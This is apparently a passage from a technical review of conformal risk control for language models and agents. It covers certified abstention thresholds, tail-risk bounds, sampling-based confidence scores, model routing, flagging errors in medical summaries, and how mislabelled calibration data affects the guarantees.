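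Methods for language models often use a simpler procedure. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) computes an upper confidence bound on the error among answered cases at each threshold, then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the limit. Because the error isn't monotone, this choice is justified only if the bound holds at all thresholds together, not just at each one separately, or if the search follows a fixed order.

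In the counterexample of Wang and colleagues, which used no confidence bound at all, the error among answered cases came to 20.8% with 25 calibration cases and a 20% limit. They also compared their anchored method with Learn then Test on question-answering benchmarks. Learn then Test answered more questions in 51 of 60 comparisons and fewer in six, even though it certifies the particular threshold in use, while the anchored method controls an average over final calibration sets. (The methods divide up the marked questions differently, so the comparison isn't quite like for like.)

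Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, get rid of the fraction. If the system answers at all, E[AL]/E[A] is at most α exactly when

E[A(L − α)] ≤ 0.

The quantity A(L − α) is defined for every case and is zero for withheld ones. For each setting, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the mean of this quantity, and the setting passes if the bound is at or below zero. The method also works for graded losses.

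The certificate also covers how useful the system is. To rule out systems that meet the limit by rarely answering, the owner sets a floor on the share of cases answered. A setting passes only if a lower confidence bound on that share reaches the floor. Among the settings that pass, the method picks the one with the highest lower bound on utility, defined as the value of answers minus the penalty for abstentions. If no setting passes, it returns INFEASIBLE. All the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

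The guarantee requires at least 32 · log(32m/δ)/π calibration cases, where m is the number of settings and π is the floor. With 100 settings, δ = 0.10 and a floor of 20%, this is about 1,660 cases. The company's 500 questions would be enough only if the owner required the assistant to answer at least about two thirds of all questions.

In 480 runs on synthetic data, the method returned INFEASIBLE 330 times, and none of the other 150 runs broke a limit. On COCO photographs, it certified settings that answered 22 percentage points more cases than a baseline built on Hoeffding's inequality. On ADE20K, another image collection, the baseline did better by 4.3 points. The ADE20K losses varied more, which widens the new method's bound, and the calibration set was too small to meet the sample-size condition. Yu and Liu therefore say the gain depends on the data.

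### Several limits at once

An owner may want to limit more than one risk, such as a joint error of at most 10% and a handover rate of at most 40% because the employees can't take more questions than that. In Learn then Test, the null hypothesis for each threshold becomes "at least one of the two risks exceeds its limit", and its p-value is the larger of the two separate p-values. If the assistant answers 35 of the 500 questions wrongly and hands over 180, the separate p-values are about 0.01 and 0.04, so the combined p-value is about 0.04.

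Taking the larger p-value is safe because if either limit is truly exceeded, that limit's p-value is unlikely to be small, and the larger of the two is at least as big. So the company doesn't have to split δ between the limits.

The method must find a sensible testing order, which is harder with several risks than with one. More caution reduces wrong answers but increases handovers, so neither end of the scale is a safe place to start. Angelopoulos and colleagues use part of the calibration data to find settings at which the p-values for all the risks are about equal, then test those settings in sequence on the rest.

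In one experiment, researchers set two thresholds for an image classifier. One decided whether a picture was too unfamiliar to label, with a 5% limit on wrongly rejecting familiar pictures. The other controlled the size of the prediction set, with a 1% limit on sets that missed the true label. The thresholds chosen by their graph-based test exceeded a limit in 10% of the random splits, the most that δ = 0.10 allows. The researchers also tuned an object detector with three thresholds, or 6,250 combinations, against three limits. All three risks met their limits, but two ended up well below them because the researchers chose among the certified settings mainly by the size of the label sets.

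The owner has to fix the limits before running these tests. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) lets the owner choose them later if the losses are monotone. It computes upper bounds that hold simultaneously for every threshold in a range, so the owner can study the whole trade-off, pick a threshold and use the bound there as the guarantee. This flexibility can require a lot of data. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived bounds of this kind to control the share of false labels, and these remained very conservative until the calibration set had around 100,000 cases.

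### Rare, large losses

A limit on the average loss can also allow a few very large losses. Suppose 5 of 100 answers have a loss of 1 and the rest have none. The average is 0.05, the same as if 50 answers had a loss of 0.1 and the rest had none. But the ten worst answers average 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

Tail risks show this difference. The value at risk (VaR) at level β is the loss that a fraction β of cases don't exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1 − β of cases, so at β = 0.9 it is the average of the worst tenth. A VaR interval averages the losses between two levels, such as the 85th and 95th percentiles, which leaves out the most extreme cases.

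Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) bound these quantities in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*. The n calibration losses at a given λ divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins, and each of m future losses falls into one of them. If cases are independent and losses don't tie, every possible combination of bin counts for the m losses is equally likely, whatever the shape of the loss distribution. With two calibration losses and two future ones, for example, there are three bins and six possible combinations, each with probability 1/6.

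For a given λ, the method rounds every future loss up to the top of its bin and computes the tail risk for each arrangement, or for a random sample if there are too many. The upper bound for that λ is the smallest value that the tail risk does not exceed in at least a share 1 − δ of the arrangements. The method then picks the least cautious λ whose bound is at most α. The guarantee applies to the tail risk in a finite batch of future cases, such as the next 500, and requires that losses never increase as λ becomes more cautious.

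Shi and colleagues tested the new method with 200 calibration cases, batches of 500, a limit of 0.4 and δ = 0.10. The loss was the share of true labels, or of tumour pixels, that the output missed. On MS COCO photographs with a VaR interval from the 85th to the 95th percentile, the best earlier method with a finite-sample guarantee never exceeded the limit in 1,000 trials, but its tail risk averaged about 0.09, well below the limit. The new method stayed within the limit in 90.4% of trials. It reduced the average distance from the limit from 0.309 to 0.066 and the average prediction set from 5.1 labels to 3.1.

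A competing method for CVaR has a guarantee that holds only as the calibration set grows to infinity. It kept the risk within the limit in about 84% of trials on all three tasks, short of the required 90%. With 200 cases, the worst fifth is only 40 losses, which is very little data for a large-sample approximation. The new method was still cautious on some data. In a task that involved labelling emotions in Reddit comments, its VaR-interval risk averaged 0.254 away from its limit, compared with 0.398 for the earlier methods.

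## Where does the score come from when the model returns only text?

When the API returns only text, the company has to produce its own score to compare with the threshold. It can ask the same question several times and count how often each answer comes back, ask the model how sure it is, or have a second model judge the answer. Calibration keeps the risk within the limit with any of these scores, so the company can choose between them based on cost and how many questions the assistant can still answer.

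### Ten replies to one question

Suppose a customer writes, "Why did you charge me twice this month?" The company sends the question to the model ten times, with random variation switched on, and gets ten differently worded replies. Six attribute the second charge to a temporary hold that the bank will release, three to a second subscription, and one to an early renewal.

Every reply is worded differently, so each has a frequency of 0.1 if the company counts exact wording. If it groups the replies by meaning, the three explanations have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A few lines of code can do the grouping when answers are numbers or option letters. For free text, the company can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, or have another model check whether two replies imply each other.

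The company can use the frequency of the most common answer as the score for deciding whether to answer. The customer gets the explanation about the temporary hold if the threshold is 0.5, but the question goes to an employee if the threshold is 0.7.

To build a prediction set, the company can rank the answers by frequency and let calibration decide how far down the ranking to go. Suppose it samples ten replies to each of 99 marked questions and finds the right answer in these places:

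| Place of the right answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| First | 82 |
| Second | 9 |
| Third | 3 |
| Never sampled | 5 |

With a risk limit of 10%, split conformal prediction takes the 90th smallest of the 99 places, which is second place because the right answer came first or second 91 times. The controller therefore returns the two most common answers, the temporary hold and the second subscription, and an employee only has to check whether the customer has two subscriptions.

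Mouzouni (2026) points out in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* that grouping replies badly makes the answer sets larger but leaves the coverage guarantee intact. On multiple-choice questions about films, matching each reply to one of the listed options cut the average set size for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 1.81 answers to 1.10.

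Frequency measures how consistent a model is, but a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it ten times out of ten. More samples then only make the wrong answer look safer. In Mouzouni's tests, going from one sample to 20 reduced the error rate of GPT-4.1's most common answer from 6.4% to 4.6% on school mathematics, but only from 24.8% to 24.0% on the film questions.

### Asking for a confidence or a verdict

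Asking the model how sure it is takes one short request instead of ten. Overconfidence alone does no harm, because calibration sets a higher threshold. But models tend to give a few round numbers, so many scores tie, and no threshold can separate the tied answers. If 30 answers share a stated confidence of 90% and the five wrong ones would exceed the limit, an employee gets all 30 questions, including the 25 that the assistant got right.

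A separate judge can reject an answer that the first model repeats every time. Judges have biases, such as a preference for long answers or for their own model's writing. These biases make the score worse, but the risk still stays within the limit if people have marked the calibration set.

Letting the judge label the calibration set is much more dangerous. Mouzouni had GPT-4.1 judge its own solutions to 82 programming problems without running them. The judge approved 91.5%, but only 64.6% passed the tests. According to those verdicts, the error rate would be 8.5%, so a controller calibrated on them with a 10% limit would let every program through, although 35.4% fail.

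### Breaking ties between frequencies

In 2024, Su and colleagues built prediction sets for language models from sampled text alone. Estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, can take 9,604 samples. But conformal prediction needs only a ranking of the answers, and they argued that a few dozen samples rank them well enough.

With so few samples, many answers share the same frequency. Their score therefore has three parts:

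N = −F + w₁ · H − w₂ · S.

A lower N is better. F is the answer's frequency among the m samples. H is the normalised entropy, which measures how scattered all the replies to the question are:

H = −(F₁ log F₁ + F₂ log F₂ + …)/log m.

S is the similarity in meaning between the answer and the most common answer to the same question. The score omits S for the most common answer itself. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much H and S count.

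Entropy makes the score differ between questions even when their leading answers are equally frequent. For the customer's question about the double charge, H is 0.39. If the four minority replies had all been different, H would be 0.53. The leading answer has a frequency of 0.6 in both cases, but its score is worse in the second because the other replies are more scattered. Similarity separates answers to the same question, so if two answers each appear once, the one closer in meaning to the leading answer ranks higher. In one test with 20 samples and a 20% limit, the average set contained nearly 6.5 answers with frequency alone and 4.27 with the full score.

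Su and colleagues compared their method with conformal methods that use logits. They ran open models as if they could see only the text. The datasets were TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and WebQuestions, which holds questions that people typed into a search engine. These were some of the average set sizes:

| Model and dataset | Risk limit | Text only | Best conformal method with logits |
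|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 20% | 2.19 | 2.25 |
| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 25% | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Llama-2-13B, WebQuestions | 35% | 5.33 | 4.54 |
| Llama-2-13B, WebQuestions | 45% | 1.60 | 1.81 |
| WizardLM, TriviaQA | 25% | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| WizardLM, TriviaQA | 35% | 1.27 | 1.37 |

The text-only score usually gave smaller sets, but it did clearly worse at the strictest limits for WebQuestions and WizardLM. Performance at strict limits depends on right answers that the model rarely gives. Frequency is probably least informative for these answers, since it can't distinguish between answers that each appear once in 20 samples.

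Sampled answers are easier to count for multiple-choice questions because the options define the groups. *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) applied frequency scores to medical questions. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, tested these scores on six open models, with 20 samples per question. They split the data at random 100 times in each of eight subjects, and the average miss rate stayed within the limit in every subject.

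### A single number for deployment

Mouzouni used the ranking of sampled answers to decide whether a system is good enough to deploy. People check the most common answer to each of n questions, and the system's reliability level is the number of right answers divided by n + 1. In the example with 99 questions, 82 right answers give a level of 82/100, or 82%. With ten samples per question, GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on school mathematics, 83.4% on MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and 69.9% on programming. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached 89.8% on the mathematics and 66.5% on MMLU.

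Mouzouni calls this reliability level a lower bound on how often the most common answer will be right, and on average over calibration sets it is. But the coverage theorem behind it requires a limit fixed in advance, and this level is computed from the calibration data. For any one calibration set, it can easily exceed the true accuracy. An owner who wants 90% confidence in the number needs a lower confidence bound, which is about 77% for 82 right answers out of 99.

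The paper also claims that coverage lands within 1/(n + 1) of its target. This holds only if scores don't tie, and scores based on rank often do. With 500 calibration questions and a 90% target, coverage should have been within about 0.2 points of the target, but on the mathematics questions it was 95.6%.

Mouzouni treats repeated sampling as a one-time cost of evaluation. But the reliability level describes the most common of ten answers, so the certificate doesn't apply if the company sends customers the first reply it gets.

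### Right answers that never appear

Suppose the owner wants prediction sets that miss the right answer at most 5% of the time. With 99 marked questions, the rule uses the 95th smallest place. The model produced the right answer for only 94 of them, so the 95th place is infinite. Even a set containing every sampled answer would not be enough to guarantee the 5% limit. The strictest limit these data can support is 6%.

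This problem is peculiar to sampling. An image classifier can always add more labels until the set contains all of them, but nobody can list every possible sentence. (A controller that hands questions over doesn't have this problem as long as the owner limits the joint error, because a handover counts as a loss of zero.)

More samples help only up to a point. *SAFER* measured how often Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, failed to produce an acceptable answer to questions about a given passage. The rate fell from 37.2% with one sample to about 22.3% with 19, levelling off as the number of samples approached 20.

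The simplest response is to accept a looser limit on the miss rate. Su and colleagues set different limits for different models and datasets because the models differed in how many questions they could cover. Some of their tests with Vicuna-7B allowed a miss rate of 65%. The guarantee still holds for all questions, but the model's ability now determines the limit.

#### Restricting the claim

Another response is to guarantee coverage only for questions the model can answer correctly. In Mouzouni's programming test, none of the 20 samples passed the tests for 26.8% of the problems. The sets covered 70.7%, short of the 90% target. Under the paper's theory, the threshold should have been infinite, but the experiments capped it at the number of distinct answers. Among solvable problems, coverage was 96.7%.

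That figure helps explain the failure, but a customer can't use it, because knowing whether a question is solvable requires knowing the right answer, or at least recognising it among the samples.

Calibrating only on matched questions, those whose samples include a right answer, has the same effect. In the company's example, 94 questions remain. At a 5% limit, the rule allows three failures among them, so the controller can return the top two answers and miss only the three right answers in third place. The guarantee is then 95% coverage if the model has sampled the right answer. Across all 99 questions, however, the same sets miss eight, or about 8%.

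#### Refusing limits that are too strict

*SAFER* puts a separate limit on the unmatched questions, in two stages:

1. The user sets a cap on the number of samples per question. For each number s up to the cap, the method counts the calibration questions with no acceptable answer among the first s samples. It computes an upper confidence bound on this miss rate and picks the smallest s whose bound is at most α. If no s passes, the method abstains and returns no sets at that limit.
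2. The method then keeps only the matched calibration questions. Conformal risk control chooses a score threshold that filters out doubtful answers, while removing every acceptable answer from at most a share β of matched questions.

The final set contains an acceptable answer if sampling finds one and the filter keeps it. The probability of this is at least (1 − α)(1 − β), so the miss rate over all questions is at most

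1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ.

With α = 5% and β = 10%, the combined limit is 14.5%. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had a miss rate of 13.2% on TriviaQA at these settings. TRON, an earlier method, ignored unmatched questions when it chose the number of samples. At a 3% limit for the sampling stage, it missed more than 6% of TriviaQA questions with another open model, OpenChat-3.5.

By default, *SAFER* counts an answer as acceptable if a program scores its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher. The guarantee therefore covers similarity to the reference, which isn't quite the same as correctness.

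Most of the experiments used token probabilities in the second stage. The test on GPT-4o-mini instead scored each answer by the share of samples with the same meaning. With α at 25%, the measured miss rate stayed at 22.9% as β rose from 5% to 20%, which raised the combined limit from 28.75% to 40%. The rate probably stayed the same because so many answers had tied frequencies that raising β didn't change the threshold.

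*SAFER* states that the combined limit on the miss rate, α + β − αβ, holds with probability at least 95% over calibration sets. The first stage supports such a claim, but the second stage uses conformal risk control, which bounds the miss rate only on average over calibration sets. At a combined limit of 55%, GPT-4o-mini's miss rate averaged 52.4% across runs, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The limit is less than one standard deviation above the mean, so probably more than 5% of the runs exceeded it.

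#### Adding "everything else"

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) makes every limit reachable by adding an artificial answer, "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model has not produced. A set that includes it always contains the right answer but is useless to the customer, so in practice the company would treat such a set as a handover.

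The aim is then to add "everything else" as rarely as possible. In the ideal version of the method, a sampled answer gets a score of one minus its probability, and "everything else" gets two minus the probability that the right answer is still unseen. The set contains whatever scores at or below the threshold. Sampled answers score at most 1, so they enter first as the threshold rises. "Everything else" enters only once the threshold reaches at least 1, starting with the questions where an unseen right answer is most likely.

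Noorani and colleagues estimate that probability by building on the Good–Turing estimator, which in its simplest form is the share of samples whose answer has appeared exactly once. For the double charge, only the early renewal appeared once, so the estimate is 1 in 10. The method keeps sampling a question as long as another sample would noticeably lower the chance that the right answer is still unseen, so it takes more samples on questions where they are likely to help.

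The proof that these choices are optimal assumes that the model gives each answer with its true probability. A model that repeats the same wrong answer ten times gets an estimate of zero, even though the right answer is unseen. The coverage guarantee holds without this assumption because calibration compensates for bad estimates, but bad estimates make more of the sets useless.

### Does internal access give better scores?

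In Su and colleagues' measurements, methods with access to token probabilities mostly produced larger prediction sets than methods that used only the text. This is surprising, because token probabilities contain information that the text does not. Mouzouni writes that methods with access to them get smaller sets, but did not test this.

Yang and Liu compared the two kinds of score by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Both scores were entropies over the answer options, one computed from 20 samples and the other from the model's probabilities. These are the averages over six models:

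| Dataset | Sample frequencies | Model probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.673 | 0.661 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.658 | 0.654 |
| MedMCQA | 0.626 | 0.618 |
| MedQA | 0.598 | 0.599 |

The differences are tiny, and neither score is good. Small differences are unsurprising for multiple choice, because the model's answer is a single token and the frequencies are a noisy estimate of the token probabilities. Frequencies may have a slight lead because Yang and Liu graded the most common sampled answer, so the frequency score and the graded answer came from the same samples.

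For free text, sampling has an advantage over token probabilities, because the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning. If there are 20 natural ways to explain a temporary hold, each may have a low probability even when the model is nearly certain of the explanation. Grouping samples by meaning counts all those wordings as the same answer. But sampling takes 10 or 20 requests per question, whereas token probabilities, where a provider offers them, come with a single reply.

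These comparisons cover older open models with at most 13 billion parameters. They test only token probabilities, so they don't show how text-only scores compare with scores from a model's activations.

### Fixing the score before calibration

Wherever the score comes from, the company has to finalise it before calibration starts or fit it on other data. Otherwise the score looks more accurate on the calibration questions than it is on new ones. A judge trained on the calibration questions could memorise which answers were wrong. Calibration would then find a threshold that seems to block all the wrong answers, even though the judge's scores for new questions may be no better than random.

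Su and colleagues set aside separate questions to choose the weights w₁ and w₂, but they computed thresholds on the calibration set before using those questions to pick the best of up to 1,681 pairs of weights. This order is risky because picking the pair with the smallest sets, for example, favours pairs whose thresholds came out too low by luck. Measured coverage stayed on target in their experiments, but the standard proof doesn't cover this procedure. Choosing the weights first and calibrating afterwards would have avoided the problem.

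The company can build the score on separate data and still keep the average error below its limit. If it uses 200 of its 500 marked questions to build the score, it has 300 left for calibration. At a 5% limit, conformal risk control then allows 14 wrong answers instead of 24, and the joint error still averages 4.98%. But the deployed risk varies more from one calibration to another, typically differing from its average by about 1.3 percentage points instead of 1.0.

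The company can still adapt the number of samples to each question. Mouzouni stopped sampling once the most common answer had a clear enough lead, which saved 45–52% of the samples compared with always drawing 20. This is allowed because the stopping rule uses only the question and the replies, not the right answer, and works the same way in calibration and deployment. If the company calibrates with ten samples per question and later switches to five, it has changed the score and needs to calibrate again.

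## How is a risk controller attached to a language model or an agent?

Suppose the software company's assistant can now also look up a customer's account, read the billing rules and issue a refund if one is due. This makes it an agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps and calls other programs, known as tools. The calibration rules stay the same, but the company has to decide what to apply them to.

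### What to decide before calibration

The owner first chooses what counts as one case, which could be an answer, a single claim within an answer, a tool call, or a whole run from the customer's request to the final reply. The controller can filter parts of a case. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, removes doubtful claims but calculates one loss per response. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) blocks individual fields of a tool call, such as a payment amount, and uses the loss of the worst field as the loss for the whole run. It also sets separate limits for different kinds of field. Both treat the larger unit as the case because claims in one response, or fields in one run, tend to go wrong together.

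The next step is to choose the action that the threshold controls. The controller can hand a case to a person, delete part of an output, flag it for a reader or send the case to a stronger model. It can also try a simpler step before involving a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a fact-checking language model searches the web when its confidence is low and passes the case to a human reviewer only if its confidence stays low.

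The loss has to fit the action the controller takes. *IntroConformal* deletes claims from a response, and its loss is the share of false claims among those that remain, or zero if none remain. A response with one false claim and three true ones has a loss of 1/4, and deleting a true claim raises it to 1/3. Because deleting more claims can increase the loss, the method uses Learn then Test.

People, a program such as a test suite, or another language model must then label the calibration cases. Finally, the owner chooses a fallback for the cases the controller stops.

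### When the fallback also causes loss

The guarantee of Angelopoulos and colleagues requires the most cautious setting to meet the limit, because the controller falls back on that setting when no threshold passes.

Suppose the company's employees answer 8% of questions wrongly and the limit is 5%. If the owner counts the employees' mistakes, the risk is 8% even if the assistant hands over every question. If the owner counts every handover as zero loss, the guarantee holds but covers only the assistant's mistakes. With 60% of questions handed over, the employees add wrong answers for 4.8% of customers, so the total could reach 9.8%. It could be higher, because the questions that reach the employees are probably harder than average.

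Agents are harder to control because some of their steps are irreversible. If the controller checks a run only at its end, it can withhold the final reply but can't reverse a refund the agent has already paid. The company must either run the controller before the payment or count the payment as a loss even when an employee takes over the run.

### Routing between two models

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, built a router for two models with competing strengths. The Primary is cheaper or more helpful. The Guardian is more accurate or safer, and can also be a person. For each question with a list of possible answers, the system works as follows:

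1. The Primary gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. The controller keeps every option whose confidence is within λ of the highest.
3. If one option remains, the system returns it. Otherwise the Guardian chooses among those that remain.

If the confidences are 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, a λ of 0.1 returns the first option, while a λ of 0.3 lets the Guardian choose between the first two.

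The loss compares the Guardian's rating of the best option overall with its rating of the best option kept. Raising λ keeps more options, so it never increases the loss. At λ = 1 every option remains and the loss is zero, so the fallback always meets the limit. This holds only because the loss measures how far the system falls short by the Guardian's ratings and doesn't count errors in those ratings.

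Overman and Bayati tested this on 684 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with GPT-4.1-nano as Primary and GPT-4.1 as Guardian. They counted a loss of 1 when GPT-4.1 would have been right but the controller had dropped the right option. They calibrated on 400 questions, tested on the other 284 and averaged over 30 random splits:

| Setting | Accuracy | Sent to GPT-4.1 | Cost per 1,000 questions |
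|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano alone | 55.9% | 0% | $0.03 |
| Limit of 25% | 62.1% | 27.7% | $0.19 |
| Limit of 10% | 76.6% | 62.1% | $0.41 |
| Limit of 5% | 80.6% | 78.9% | $0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 83.3% | 100% | $0.62 |

A 10% limit guarantees that average accuracy is at most ten points below GPT-4.1's, which here means at least 73.3%. It does not limit the share of wrong answers to 10%, and 23.4% of the answers here were wrong.

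Compared with using GPT-4.1 for everything, the 10% limit cuts the cost by about a third and the 5% limit by only 16%. A router that picked models at random for the same average cost was 3.1 points less accurate than the one using the confidence score at the 10% limit, but 1.1 points more accurate at the 25% limit. So most of the improvement down the table comes from paying for more GPT-4.1 calls, and the confidence score adds a few points at best.

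The only output the router needs from the Primary is its written reply, which includes the Primary's confidence in each option. An unreadable reply counts as equal confidence in every option. The router also needs a list of options, and Overman and Bayati tested it only on tasks that supply one.

They also used it to trade helpfulness against safety on 3,552 prompts. Each prompt came with two ready-made replies, and the more helpful one was less safe. Average safety losses stayed within every limit they set. The Guardian in this test was a rule that looked up human safety ratings, so the result shows what the router can do with a perfect safety judge, which a deployed system would not have.

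### Flagging errors in medical summaries

A doctor who receives an AI-written summary of a patient's record needs to know if the summary contains false statements or omits important facts. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) controls these two risks separately. It shows the full summary, marks suspicious sentences, and points to sentences in the source that the summary may have left out.

The scores come from a judge, GPT-5-mini, which rates each sentence five times on a three-point scale. The judge reads the source and the summary and returns text, so the system needs no access to any model's internals. GPT-5 labelled the calibration documents, using human-written summaries as a guide to what matters.

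To catch false statements, the controller flags every summary sentence whose support score is at or below λ. The loss is 1 if any false sentence in a document is left unflagged, and 0 otherwise. Raising λ only adds flags, so conformal risk control applies and bounds the average loss.

To catch omissions, the controller shows the doctor a source sentence if it scores at least τ for importance and at least γ for absence from the summary. The loss is the share of true omissions that the controller fails to show. Raising τ while lowering γ can hide some sentences and reveal others, so the pairs of thresholds have no single order from most to least cautious. Bedi and colleagues therefore use Learn then Test on 441 pairs. They start with τ = γ = 0, which shows the whole source and has zero loss, and test the pairs in order of increasing τ + γ. They then use the certified pair that gives the doctor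 the least to read. The guarantee holds for that particular pair with 95% confidence.

The thresholds τ and γ had to be calibrated together. When τ was calibrated alone and a fixed γ was then added, the second condition hid sentences that the first would have shown. The average loss rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, depending on the dataset, against a limit of 15%.

With the full method and the same limit, both risks averaged below 15% on all five datasets. The hallucination controller flagged 8–24% of summary sentences, whereas rejecting whole summaries under the same limit would have discarded 28–84% of them. The omission controller was less useful. It showed doctors 26–29% of the source for short records but 62–72% for long ones. For one hospital's discharge records, that meant 236 sentences per patient, so the doctor would be rereading most of the record. At least one omission still stayed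 hidden in 56–94% of the long documents, because the limit applies to the share of omissions missed.

The loss also treats a flagged error as harmless, which is true only if the doctor acts on the flag. Three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half with the system's help. With that help, the share of omissions that they or the system pointed out rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in review time. But the clinicians edited flagged and unflagged false sentences at similar rates. The controller can meet its limit on unflagged errors even if many flagged errors stay in the final summary.

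### Why an agent's steps are not separate cases

If the company records 500 runs of 20 steps each, it can't treat the 10,000 steps as exchangeable calibration cases, because the order of steps within a run matters. The agent must find the account before it can issue the refund, and opening the wrong account spoils every step that follows. The controller also affects later steps, because an agent whose tool call is blocked may try another route that appears in none of the recorded runs. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* tested its controller on recorded runs, so its results don't account for this replanning.

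Accurate confidence at each step does not guarantee accurate confidence in the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an agent that takes two steps, both decided by the same coin flip. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds. In both cases 50% is the correct confidence for each step, but multiplying the two gives 25%, which is wrong for the run.

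A union bound avoids this problem by adding up the error limits. If each of ten steps has at most a 1% chance of error, the chance of any error in the run is at most 10%, regardless of how the steps depend on each other. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) uses this bound as its baseline and notes that it is too cautious when errors tend to occur together. The company would still have to establish each 1% limit by comparing the same step across many runs.

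It may also be unclear what counts as a correct step. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), long tasks often have many valid solutions, so only the final outcome gives a reliable label. A successful run can still include a mistaken step, such as searching the wrong page before trying again.

Treating the whole run, or trajectory, as one case removes most of these difficulties. Steps may depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. But the company then has 500 cases instead of 10,000, and someone has to judge each run as a whole.

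Separate runs can also be related. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied how often an automatic judge can decide whether an agent has completed its task. In one collection, 512 runs shared only 32 tasks, and runs of the same task mostly succeeded or failed together, so by a standard correction they held as much information as 39 independent runs. A certificate that treated the runs as independent let the judge decide 98% of cases with a 20% limit on its error. When they resampled the tasks, the error exceeded that limit 17.5% of the time instead of the promised 5%, although they could not make this certificate fail in simulations with known error rates. Their alternative resamples whole tasks, but its guarantee is only approximate. The methods they tried with exact guarantees, such as using one run per task, certified nothing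 on any of seven collections. Their judge's score uses token probabilities, but the certificate would work with any score.

### Scoring a whole run

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to whole runs. Each step j gets a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the score of a run with T steps is

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T).

Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 give the run a score S of 0.35. The system accepts the run if S is at most λ, so a lower λ is more cautious here. Otherwise it withholds the answer, searches again, calls a safer tool or asks a person. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a failed run and 0 otherwise. The guarantee therefore limits the joint error, which is the probability that a run fails and the system accepts it.

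A run counts as failed if any step failed, even if the final answer looks fine. Opoku and Banahene show that a controller that checks only final answers can miss such failures. It accepts every run with a good-looking answer and a hidden error in an earlier step, and calibrating on answers alone doesn't limit how often this happens. In a question-answering test, the answer-only controller accepted failed runs in 12.2% of cases, above the 8% limit. A controller that scored the whole run reduced this to 1.0% and intervened slightly less often. This definition of failure is strict, however, because a run still counts as failed if the agent recovers from a bad search.

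The hardest test used an agent that retrieved passages and called a counting tool, on tasks deliberately harder than the calibration ones. The full method, which also adjusts for drift in tools and retrieval, accepted failed runs in 5.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the answer-only controller. The full method intervened in 86.4% of runs. Retrieval failed in 91.4% of all runs, so at most 8.6% were free of failure, and the method accepted nearly all of these. However, about 40% of the runs it accepted had failed.

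The controller needs access to the agent's steps but not to the language model's internals. Its scores can use the retriever's confidence, error messages from tools, or the output of a program that checks sources. A company can collect all of these if it built its own agent around a closed model, but not if it bought a finished agent and sees only the final reply. The experiments used scripted agents without a commercial language model, so they demonstrate the statistics but not how well the scores would work on a real agent.

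### When the labels are wrong

All these guarantees cover the loss as someone labelled it. Bedi and colleagues measured the difference by asking two clinicians to label 46 of the documents that GPT-5 had labelled. These are the results for 15 notes of conversations between doctors and patients:

| Labels from | Notes with an unflagged false sentence | Average share of omissions not shown |
|---|---|---|
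| GPT-5 | 7% | 3.3% |
| Clinician 1 | 20% | 6.7% |
| Clinician 2 | 27% | 21.0% |

The limit was 15% for both risks. There were so few notes that the values in the first column correspond to just one, three and four documents, and the clinicians disagreed about what mattered. On 16 hospital records the gap was much smaller, and both risks stayed below 15% under either clinician's labels. So the labelled risk can be well below the risk that doctors would find, but this sample is too small to estimate by how much.

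The kind of labelling error matters more than the number of errors. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a controller for language models that judge which of two answers is better. When up to 20% of its calibration labels were flipped at random, the true risk stayed below the limit and even fell. If 5% of accepted judgements are wrong and a tenth of the labels are flipped at random, the apparent error rises to 14%, because many more right judgements now look wrong than wrong ones look right. Calibration then chooses a stricter threshold. With 20% of the labels flipped, many versions of the system accepted almost nothing.

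A labeller that overlooks errors has the opposite effect. Bedi and colleagues removed some of GPT-5's hallucination labels and calibrated again. When they removed a fifth at random, the risk on the conversation notes rose from 12.2% to 14.7%. When they removed labels mainly from false sentences that the judge also trusted, the risk on discharge records rose from 12.8% to 27.1%, because calibration needs those labels to set a strict enough threshold. This is a realistic worry because GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini belong to the same model family and may make the same mistakes.

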